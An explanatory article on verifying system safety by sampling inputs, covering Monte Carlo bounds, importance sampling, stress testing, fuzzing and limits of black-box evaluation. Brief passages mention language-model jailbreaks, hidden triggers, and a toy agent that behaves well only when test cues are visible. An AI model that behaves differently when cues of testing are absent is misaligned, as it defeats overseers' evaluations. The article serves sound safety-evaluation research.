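# What Sampling a System's Inputs Cannot Show About Its Safety

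## What does it mean to verify safety by sampling inputs?

Safety validation means checking that a system behaves safely in the surroundings where people will use it. Engineers who build automated cars, robots and aircraft collision-avoidance systems do much of this by running the system, usually in a simulator, through many situations and counting how often something goes wrong. This is input sampling, because the tester draws the situations from the set of possible ones, either at random or with a search algorithm. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) says that testers then call a system safe if they have explored the situations adequately and found no failure, or if they have estimated the probability of failure and it is below an acceptable threshold.

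Both grounds rest on what the system did during the runs. People usually want to know about the system itself, including its wiring, clock and chips, and drawing conclusions about the system from the runs takes some care with definitions.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) simulated an automated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road, while a pedestrian starts to cross at about 1.4 metres per second. They chose the simplest representative scenario they could, and later papers have reused it. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely if nothing disturbs the scene.

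The system under test is the thing whose safety is in question, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. The boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. Koren and colleagues include only the driving model, the software that decides when to brake, in the system under test. They treat the sensors, and the filter that smooths the sensor readings, as separate modules of the simulator. A claim that the car is safe must cover a wider system that also includes the sensors, the computer and the brakes. From here on, "the car" means this wider system.

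The input space is the set of things the tester can vary from one run to the next. In this example, the tester chooses the pedestrian's starting position and speed, then sets six numbers at every time step: two for the pedestrian's acceleration (along the road and across it), two for the error in the car's reading of the pedestrian's position, and two for the error in its reading of the pedestrian's velocity. Koren and colleagues found that one of their search methods needed at least 100 steps to cover the encounter. With 100 steps, a single input is a list of 600 numbers describing the whole crossing. They assigned each input a probability using bell curves centred on zero, so that on average the pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction and the sensors are accurate. They acknowledged that real pedestrians react to cars and get distracted, and left a more realistic model for later work.

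The last ingredient is the specification, the requirement that determines whether each run counts as safe or unsafe. Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time, so that a computer can judge each run without ambiguity. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Software testers call whatever judges the runs the test oracle. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, call an input failure-causing if the oracle finds that the system does not behave as expected on it.

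A collision is easy to recognise in a simulator, but it is harder to decide whether collisions are the right thing to count. In some of the crashes that Koren and colleagues found, the pedestrian turned and walked into the car. They blamed the pedestrian and remarked that such runs give the car's designer nothing to fix. In another crash the car was to blame, because its driving model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. A rule that counted only collisions caused by the car would keep the second kind of run and discard the first, even though the car and the inputs were unchanged. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the correct behaviour in the same scenario as a safe stop before the crosswalk. Under that specification, a car that passed in front of the pedestrian without touching anyone would fail. The requirement has no such physical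 form for software that answers questions. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer and co-author of several of these papers, gives the example of a chatbot that should explain why flint sparks but not how to build a bomb.

### From fault to failure

The usual vocabulary for what goes wrong inside a system comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A *failure* is an event at the system's boundary in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Here it means a visible violation of the specification. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's internal state, which may or may not lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error. If a programmer mistypes a sign in the code that predicts where a pedestrian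 will be, and the car hits the pedestrian as a result, the mistyped sign is the fault, the wrong predicted position in the car's memory is the error, and the collision is the failure.

A fault may not cause an error, and an error may not cause a failure. A fault stays dormant until some input or condition activates it. The mistyped sign, for example, might matter only for pedestrians who walk backwards. Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or never need it. Redundancy may also stop the error from causing a failure. Engineers build in redundancy for this purpose, and nearly every system also has some by accident.

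Suppose the car has two braking channels, either of which can stop it on its own, and the second is dead. The car still brakes perfectly in front of every pedestrian. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking errors through redundancy also hides the gradual loss of that redundancy, up to the point where the loss is fatal. The car industry calls this kind of fault a "latent dual-point fault", and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the volume of guidelines to the functional-safety standard ISO 26262, lists it in the classification of hardware faults. The chip maker Microchip, in its *Abbreviations and Definitions*, describes a latent fault as one that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within a set interval. The fault does not make the car unsafe by itself, but if the first channel then fails, the car has no working brakes.

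FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated driving, describes intermittent faults, which appear and disappear, for instance when a component is close to breaking down. Software has similar faults. Avižienis and colleagues hold that most faults remaining in large, complex programs are "elusive", meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which makes them very hard to reproduce.

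So a tester can see no failure even though the system has a fault, and this happens in ordinary code. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) examines the software of a pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood. The program keeps data in a circular buffer, and its developers had written seven test cases meant to cover every path through the buffer code. All seven passed, even though the buffer had room only for values of the small type *char* and the program was storing larger integers in it. The tests happened to use only numbers small enough to fit.

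Testing other inputs could have revealed the oximeter's fault but not the dead brake channel, and much of what follows depends on this difference. The oximeter's fault had a manifestation, meaning a difference that a fault makes to observed behaviour on at least one input under the conditions of the test. A larger integer would have exposed the buffer, but the testers had not tried one. No choice of pedestrian would expose the dead brake channel as long as the first channel works and the tester watches only whether the car hits anyone, because a car with one live channel then produces the same record as a car with two.

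A system can also be unsafe when no part of it is broken. The driving model that ignored people on the kerb ran as written. Avižienis and colleagues would class this as a development fault, but the car industry has a separate standard for it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the specification or performance of a function is insufficient, and expressly excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Varying the inputs is a natural way to look for these insufficiencies, since certain pedestrian inputs can expose them. Koren and colleagues found the kerb problem this way and suggested that the car look beyond the kerb.

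### Black boxes, white boxes and proof

A tester who uses only inputs and outputs treats the system as a black box. White-box methods also use the code, parameters or internal states. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its inner model is either unknown or too complicated to reason about, so the label can depend as much on the tester's situation as on the system. For example, the owner of a large neural network can read every number in it and may still have no better option than to run it.

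A second distinction is between estimating and proving. An estimate comes from a sample of runs and leaves some uncertainty about the others, while a proof covers every case within its assumptions. White-box methods and proof often go together, but engineers can also use their knowledge of a design merely to think up harder test scenarios, according to the survey's summary for the Stanford AI Lab. Someone could also, in principle, prove a black box safe by trying every input. At the crossing, that would be impractical. Even if each of the six numbers could take only ten values, there would be a million combinations at each step and $10^{600}$ possible histories over 100 steps.

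The word "verify" can be confusing here because researchers define it differently. Corso and colleagues use "verification" to mean proving that a system meets its requirements, and "validation" to mean making sure that it serves its purpose where people will use it. Under these definitions, sampling is a form of validation. Avižienis and colleagues use "verification" more broadly to include testing, and call it dynamic if it involves running the system and static if it does not. "Verifying safety by sampling" uses the word in this broader sense and does not imply proof.

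Testers accept the weaker result because proofs are hard to scale. Proof methods have to account for every possible execution, and Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that they often fail on large problems for this reason. They reported that proofs about small neural networks were feasible, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. Black-box sampling needs only the ability to run the system, so it works on almost anything. If no failure turns up, they write, confidence grows with further sampling. How much it grows is a statistical question, which they listed in their summary for the Stanford AI Lab among those that still need work. In the 2025 interview, Kochenderfer said that one can always run more simulations, and that there is no hard guarantee that the model used for them did not miss something.

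### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues sort the field by the tester's goal. In the notation used here, $\mathbf{x}$ is a history of inputs, such as the 600 numbers of one crossing, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is everything that then happens in the simulation. The specification is $\psi$, so $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ means the run violates it.

The least demanding task is *falsification*, which means finding any $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. One collision is enough, however odd the pedestrian's behaviour. A single run can refute a safety requirement because the requirement is that some bad event never happens. If the requirement were instead that something good must *eventually* happen, no finite run could refute it, since the good event might have happened after the run stopped.

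*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the history with the highest $p(\mathbf{x})$ among all those that end in failure, where $p$ is the model of how probable each history is. Koren and colleagues did this by scoring each crash on how far the pedestrian and the sensors departed from expected behaviour, with zero for no departure. When the pedestrian started two metres from the centre of the car's lane, the highest-scoring crash they found scored −62, and the pedestrian had to veer towards the car to cause it. From four metres, the highest score was −1.7, for a crash in which the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual and simply arrived in the road at the wrong moment. A tester doing plain falsification would have recorded one collision in each case and might not have noticed that the second was far more worrying.

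The remaining task is *failure probability estimation*. The quantity is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

the average, over histories drawn from $p$, of a marker that equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not. In the plainest version the tester simulates a million crossings, sees 20 collisions and reports a rate of 2 in 100,000. Corso and colleagues note that this is the figure that matters for acceptance and certification. It also depends heavily on $p$. If real pedestrians swerve more than the simulated ones, the true rate will differ, and Kochenderfer warns that a coarse or unrealistic model can make a tester grossly underestimate or overestimate how safe the system is.

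Sampling is only one way to validate a system. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) first shows how to put validation problems into a common form, then covers falsification and failure probability estimation. According to Penguin Random House's description, it goes on to reachability analysis, explainability and runtime monitoring. Reachability analysis uses a mathematical model to work out which states a system could ever reach, without running it. Runtime monitoring means watching the system while it is in use.

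### What the tester holds fixed

All three tasks use the same function $f$, whose only argument is the inputs. Corso and colleagues state the assumption this requires: "we assume that the environment and the system are fixed". Disturbances are then the only way to affect what happens. The assumption is sensible because without it two runs with the same inputs could end differently, and the search would have little to guide it.

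Input sampling is limited because it varies only the inputs. It holds everything else fixed, so it cannot show what would happen if those other things were different. In the crossing example, they include the condition of the brakes, the health of the processor, the software configuration and the time since the car's computer last restarted. These are internal conditions, which affect behaviour but which the tester does not vary. The time since the last restart is easy to overlook. The simulator that Koren and colleagues used returns to its initial state before each run, as simulators generally do, so a million crossings amount to a million very short trips in a freshly started car. Each trip is too short for a clock that drifts a little every hour to drift noticeably.

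A similar caveat applies in computer security, where testers use fuzzers, programs that feed many generated inputs to other software. *STADS* (2018) sets out a statistical framework for fuzzing and limits its estimates to the inputs the fuzzer can generate and the program being tested.

A tester can turn some internal conditions into inputs. Sensor noise arguably belongs to the car's own hardware, but Koren and colleagues made it an input so that their search could cover hardware failures as well as pedestrians. A tester could do the same for the brakes by adding a switch to the simulator that disables one channel. This only works if the tester thinks to add the switch and the simulator models the brakes in enough detail to have two channels.

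## How do the sampling methods work, and what do they guarantee?

After defining the possible inputs and the specification, a tester must decide which inputs to run and what to conclude from the results. If the tester draws inputs from the distribution $p$ that describes real use, they can use the results to infer how often the system fails. If they search for failures instead, they usually find them much sooner, but they can't infer how often the system fails from a search that finds none. Importance sampling combines the two methods by searching for failures first, then correcting the failure count for how the inputs were chosen.

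### Plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo, described earlier, divides the number of failures by the number $N$ of histories drawn from $p$. The estimate is right on average for any system, but it is imprecise when failures are rare. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance, which is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value, as $(1-P_{\text{fail}})/(P_{\text{fail}}N)$. For rare failures this is roughly one divided by the expected number of failures, so precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. The estimate from the earlier example, 20 collisions in a million crossings, has a typical error of about 22%. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 failures, which would require about 100 million runs if the true rate were one in a million.

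### What a clean record is worth

Often there are no failures at all. The estimate is then zero, which nobody should take literally, but a clean record does limit how high the failure probability can plausibly be. If each run fails with probability $P$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-P)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $P$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

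$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-P) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $P$, $\ln(1-P)$ is close to $-P$, so $P \approx 3/n$. If the true failure probability were higher than that, a clean record would come up less than one time in 20. To show a rate below one in a million, the tester needs 2,995,731 runs, or about three million, without a single failure.

The calculation uses the fact that no run failed. General-purpose inequalities can require far more runs. Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality, which for the same case gives $2e^{-2nP^2}$ in place of $(1-P)^n$. When $P$ is one in a million, this expression falls to 5% after about 1.8 trillion runs.

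*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes real software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings required it. The design requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and the operator offered to demonstrate this by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, 4,603 failure-free demands would have been enough. The target was modest because the plant had other defences, including a simple shutdown system that used no software.

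The bound rests on four assumptions, and the reactor case shows what it takes to meet them.

- **The runs are independent.** Littlewood and Wright thought this reasonable because real demands on a reactor come far apart, and the system probably carries no memory of one demand into the next after a restart. In a deterministic simulator, three million runs that repeat the same 3,000 crossings a thousand times each are worth only 3,000 runs, and the limit is one in a thousand.
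- **The inputs represent real use.** The parties agreed that the operator's simulator produced demands with the right statistics.
- **The judge is correct.** The parties also accepted that they could tell whether the software had handled each demand properly. If a judge notices only half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$.
- **The system does not change.** The software that goes into service must be the software that passed, in the same condition.

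The last assumption causes trouble as soon as a test fails, because a regulator will insist that engineers fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright object to simply repeating the original test after the fix, because doing so ignores the earlier failure, and a system retested often enough will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. Under their alternative rule, a system that fails on the 1,000th demand must next complete 5,635 demands without failure. Even this rule is somewhat generous to the repair, since it ignores the possibility that the fix introduces a new and worse fault.

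They also warn against treating "99% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand" as if the rate were one in a thousand. The remaining 1% of the probability could lie anywhere between one in a thousand and certain failure, and the test gives no information about where.

### One in a billion

The targets for aircraft are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

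Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure probability fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer. For a failure rate of one in a billion *per hour*, the waits are ten times shorter, or about 114,000 years for one copy.

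Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program improves as its bugs are removed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to about 0.0008 with six removed. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the later bugs rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

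The other way to shorten the wait is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives inputs infrequently. If one arrives each month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is 16 days. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, and Butler and Finelli saw little room to test it faster. Cheap simulation now helps somewhat, since a million simulated copies running in real time would cut the wait for Butler and Finelli's ten-hour mission to a little over a year. The tester would then have to believe that the simulator correctly reproduces events that happen once in ten billion hours.

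According to a footnote in their paper, the calculation assumes that the failure probability per input stays constant over the mission. That assumption may not hold for a system that ages while it runs. If it does not, the tester has to put the system into the state it would be in after one hour, two hours and so on, and run a separate test for each state.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a person should expect after $t_0$ hours without a failure. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate $\lambda$, so the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Someone who starts out treating every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible will, after the clean period, weight each value by $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the survival chance over these weights gives

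$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. An even chance of another billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of observation first.

This result assumes that engineers start from ignorance, but they seldom do. They may know the design, the team and the record of similar products. But the conclusion then depends almost entirely on their prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure but will test for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that other evidence could not justify a belief that strong.

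### Statistical model checking

Ordinary model checking proves a property by exploring every state of a mathematical model. Statistical model checking keeps the formal specification, usually a temporal-logic formula, but replaces the exploration with random runs and a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a tolerable failure probability $p_0$ and tests whether $P_{\text{fail}} < p_0$. The tester also sets limits on the risk of rejecting a system that meets the threshold and the risk of accepting one that does not. Tighter limits require more runs. In some versions the tester fixes the number of runs beforehand, and in others the tester checks after each run whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

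The reactor test has the same logic, and the system passes if it has no failures in 4,603 demands. A Bayesian version replaces the test with a probability distribution over $P_{\text{fail}}$ and updates it after every run. Littlewood and Wright found that starting from a uniform distribution gives almost identical answers and requires exactly one fewer demand.

For components that use machine learning, some researchers regard this kind of statement as the most that anyone can hope for. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that an absolute guarantee is infeasible because the environment is uncertain. They aim instead for

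$$P(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta,$$

where err is the probability that the component gives a wrong answer on inputs drawn from real use. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate one is prepared to tolerate and $\delta$ is the risk that the sample was misleading. A clean record of $n$ runs gives a bound of this kind, with $\epsilon = 3/n$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

Bensalem and colleagues do not think that a neural network can meet even this guarantee on its own, because its failures are too easy to find. They propose pairing it with a runtime monitor that compares each new input with clusters of past cases and accepts or rejects the network's decision accordingly. Testers would bound the error rate within each cluster and, separately, how often the monitor misjudges whether an input falls in a trusted cluster. They leave combining these bounds into a single guarantee to future work.

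### Importance sampling

Importance sampling attacks the cost of rare failures directly. The tester draws histories from a different distribution $q$, called the proposal, which makes failures more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much less likely it is in real use, with a weight of $w(\mathbf{x}) = p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$. The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the number of all runs:

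$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failing }\mathbf{x}} w(\mathbf{x}).$$

Suppose that pedestrians swerve towards the car in one crossing out of 10,000, that a tenth of these swerves end in a collision, and that there are no other collisions. The true collision rate is one in 100,000, so plain Monte Carlo needs 100,000 runs on average for each collision. If a tester instead makes half of all simulated pedestrians swerve, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 collisions. Each collision has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated rate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 1{,}000$, which is again one in 100,000.

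The correction works because $q$ cancels. Averaging $p/q$ over draws from $q$ gives the same result as averaging 1 over draws from $p$, provided that $q$ is above zero for every failing history that $p$ allows. Corso and colleagues require this of the proposal. If some pedestrians also sprint into the road but the proposal contains no sprinters, the estimate leaves out every collision they cause, however many runs the tester adds.

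A proposal that includes sprinters but makes them too rare is almost as bad. If they appear in one of every 1,000 real crossings but only one of every million simulated ones, a tester who runs 1,000 simulations will almost certainly see none, and the estimate will be too low. If one appears and the car hits him, that collision has a weight of 1,000 and alone pushes the estimated failure probability to 1. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Very large weights are a useful warning sign, but they appear only if the tester happens to draw one of the undersampled failures.

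The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probability. Specifying it requires knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so practical methods approximate it in steps. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of histories, refits the proposal to the most dangerous ones, and repeats. Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester might first find crossings where the car passes within five metres of the pedestrian, then restart from those to find passes within four metres, and so on down to contact. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of failure is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage and stages that behave independently, 6,000 runs give an error of about 23%. Plain Monte Carlo would need over 18 million runs to achieve the same error.

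Splitting needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, and software that handles language often has no obvious one. *SCARCE* (2026) learns such a measure from data and applies it to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that practitioners in the car industry already use subset simulation and related techniques, but see scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

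Much of the recent progress concerns language models, which pick each token, or small piece of text, partly at random. A model can therefore behave well a thousand times on one prompt and badly the next time. To measure this, researchers keep the prompt fixed and sample the series of random choices. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model tuned to write code that compares secret passwords safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures either before or after the tuning, so they could not show whether the tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to settle the question by brute force.

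The method shifts the model's token probabilities in the direction opposite to the tuning, past those of the original model, until the failure is common. The tester labels one batch of outputs from this altered model, then estimates the real model's failure rate from the number of failures and how the probability of each failing output changes along the path between the two models. In 37 of 41 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement, and about 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates down to roughly $10^{-5}$. Reweighting sometimes missed badly on longer pieces of code, where the failure can take several forms and the altered model does not always produce all of them.

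Yang and colleagues estimate the probabilities of even rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the unwanted event often, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting so far that the importance weights become unstable, and use the copy as the proposal. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For one family of events rarer than $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, even with training included. The estimates are still rough, but they are good enough to tell whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a billion. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability on average.

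### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for any failure, without estimating how often failures occur. A yes-or-no verdict gives little guidance for this search, because nearly every run comes back as "no failure". Testers therefore replace it with a number, called robustness, that measures how far a run stayed from violating the specification. For the earlier rule about keeping two aircraft apart, the margin at each moment is the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$, where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The robustness of the run is its smallest margin, and a negative value means the run violated the rule.

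The search then becomes an optimisation problem. In simulated annealing, for example, the tester starts from one history, changes it slightly and runs it again. The search keeps the new history if its robustness is lower, and sometimes even if it is higher, to avoid getting stuck where every small change raises robustness. Robustness helps only if it changes gradually on the way to a failure, and Corso and colleagues note that it can change abruptly, or that one large-valued variable can dominate it.

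A single counterexample can also give a narrow picture of what goes wrong. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, instead sample a set of failures, favouring those that are both severe and plausible. They separate the parameters a designer controls from those the designer cannot control, such as the wind around a drone swarm. They vary only the uncontrolled parameters when searching for failures, and change the design in a separate step to repair the failures they find.

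### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) searches for the *most likely* path to a failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Lee tested the method on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Koren and colleagues applied it to the pedestrian crossing, where it runs as a loop. The program chooses a disturbance, meaning a small change in the pedestrian's motion and the sensor noise. The simulator moves forward one step and outputs whether there was a collision and how unusual the disturbance was. The program then receives a reward and chooses the next disturbance. After the last step, it starts again from the beginning.

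The reward guides the search. Each step carries a small penalty, which is larger if the disturbance is unusual. A collision adds no further penalty, but a run that ends without one is penalised 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. A near miss at three metres therefore adds a penalty of 13,000. The program first learns to make the two collide, and then to do so with less and less unusual behaviour.

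A badly chosen reward can keep the search from finding failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that without the reward's distance term, a program rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. Their alternative algorithm, which explores a tree of possible histories before it trains a policy, found failures without that term.

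Until recently, researchers had tried these searches mostly on simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in front. Plain Monte Carlo produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise histories produced collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but with less improbable noise than in the adaptive stress testing collisions.

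The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 clean runs are better evidence of the crash rate, and they put its 95% upper limit at 0.15% under the assumed noise. The search also tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. When Warner and colleagues grouped the adaptive stress testing failures by their noise patterns, they found only three kinds.

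Any failure a search finds is a real failure of the simulated system, and engineers can replay it. If the search finds none, the $3/n$ bound does not apply, because the runs were not random draws from real use. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well a set of tests covers the input space, such as the radius of the largest ball that contains no tested point. Each crossing is described by 600 numbers, so even millions of tests leave very large gaps.

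### The same space, sampled faster

All these methods change how soon a tester reaches a failing input, but they add no inputs to the space. In the importance sampling formula, $q$ cancels, leaving the same $P_{\text{fail}}$ that plain Monte Carlo would eventually reach for the same $f$. Warner and colleagues varied only the noise in the truck's reading of the nearest vehicle's position, so neither the 2,000 random runs nor the 300 guided ones could have revealed a failure that needs a worn brake or a wrong speed reading.

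In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each generated input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next insect belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of insects caught. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more still to find.

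Böhme ran the popular fuzzer AFL on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. An input that caused a new kind of crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes such a crash is no higher than the chance of a new path. By a related estimate, the fuzzer had already found 98% of the reachable paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crashes.

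These estimates are much more informative than "no crashes yet", and a tester can use them to judge when further fuzzing is no longer worthwhile. But, as Böhme notes, they hold only for AFL's search space, the inputs it can make by altering a set of starting files. The 5,408 paths are an estimate of how many AFL could ever find from those files, and the program may have others.

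## Why can more samples not reveal a fault that no tested input triggers?

To bring the internal conditions back into the function $f(\mathbf{x})$, write behaviour as $f(\mathbf{x}, c)$, where $c$ stands for all of them together during the run. The probability of failure in real use is then a sum over conditions:

$$P_{\text{total}} = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{failure}\mid c).$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of real use that occurs in condition $c$, and $P(\text{failure}\mid c)$ is how often the system fails in that condition.

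A tester who runs every crossing on a car in perfect working order, condition $c_0$, estimates $P(\text{failure}\mid c_0)$ and none of the other terms. Suppose cars spend 99.9% of their driving time in $c_0$, and three million crossings without a failure have put the failure probability there below one in a million. The other 0.1% of driving happens in conditions the tester never tried, where the car might always fail or never fail. The total failure probability could therefore be anything from zero to just over one in a thousand. Another three million crossings without a failure would lower the limit for $c_0$ to one in two million, but the untested conditions could still contribute up to one in a thousand.

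Testers can close this gap by drawing the system's condition, as well as its inputs, from real use, for example by testing cars picked at random off the road instead of one well-kept test car. Conditions then appear in the tests about as often as they do in use, and nobody has to know which conditions exist. This is a good reason to value long trials in service, although they are slow when failures are rare. Simulators rarely sample conditions this way, because they start every run from the same clean state.

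### Three reasons for a clean record

A system can pass many tests and still fail in use when the inputs that make it fail are rare. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. If the car cannot handle snow and one test run in a thousand is snowy, the tester will find the problem by running more tests.

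If the simulator cannot produce snow, more runs cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in snow, because the failing inputs lie outside the tested space. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent in a toy grid world that behaves well when it can see blue guardrails but takes a shortcut through lava when they are absent. If every test scene has guardrails, the agent will pass any number of tests. Once the tester adds scenes without them, ordinary sampling quickly exposes the fault.

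For the car with a dead second brake channel, adding new kinds of input does not help either. The tester has to change the condition, for example by disabling the first channel, or measure something else, such as the pressure in each channel. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes a related argument that an AI evaluation can certify only distinctions the evaluator can perceive, and that a pass from an evaluator that is too coarse looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. An evaluator that records only collisions is too coarse to detect the dead second channel.

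More sampling helps only if the failing inputs are rare but within the tested space. When no test has failed, the tester cannot tell whether any failing inputs are rare within that space or lie outside it.

### A lower bound on the tester's error

Srivastava turned this into a theorem. A tester draws $m$ inputs independently from a test distribution, sees only the outputs, and then estimates the average loss in real use, where each run has a loss between 0 and 1. Some inputs are triggers, meaning that a hidden fault changes the system's behaviour on them. The result depends on three quantities besides $m$:

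- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger, which may be much larger.
- $L$ is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs.

However the tester turns the record into an estimate, there is a system for which the expected error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares two systems, a safe one and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. Their true risks in real use differ by at least $\delta L$. The tester runs both systems on the same $m$ randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of these inputs is a trigger and the two records are the same. The tester must then report the same estimate for both systems, so the two errors add up to at least $\delta L$. The expected errors therefore add up to at least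 $\delta L(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and one of them is at least half of that.

This short version of the argument gives a slightly stronger bound, with 2 in the denominator instead of 4. Srivastava loses the factor of two by first converting the estimate into a guess about which system is under test and then counting only the wrong guesses. The factor does not change how the bound depends on $m$.

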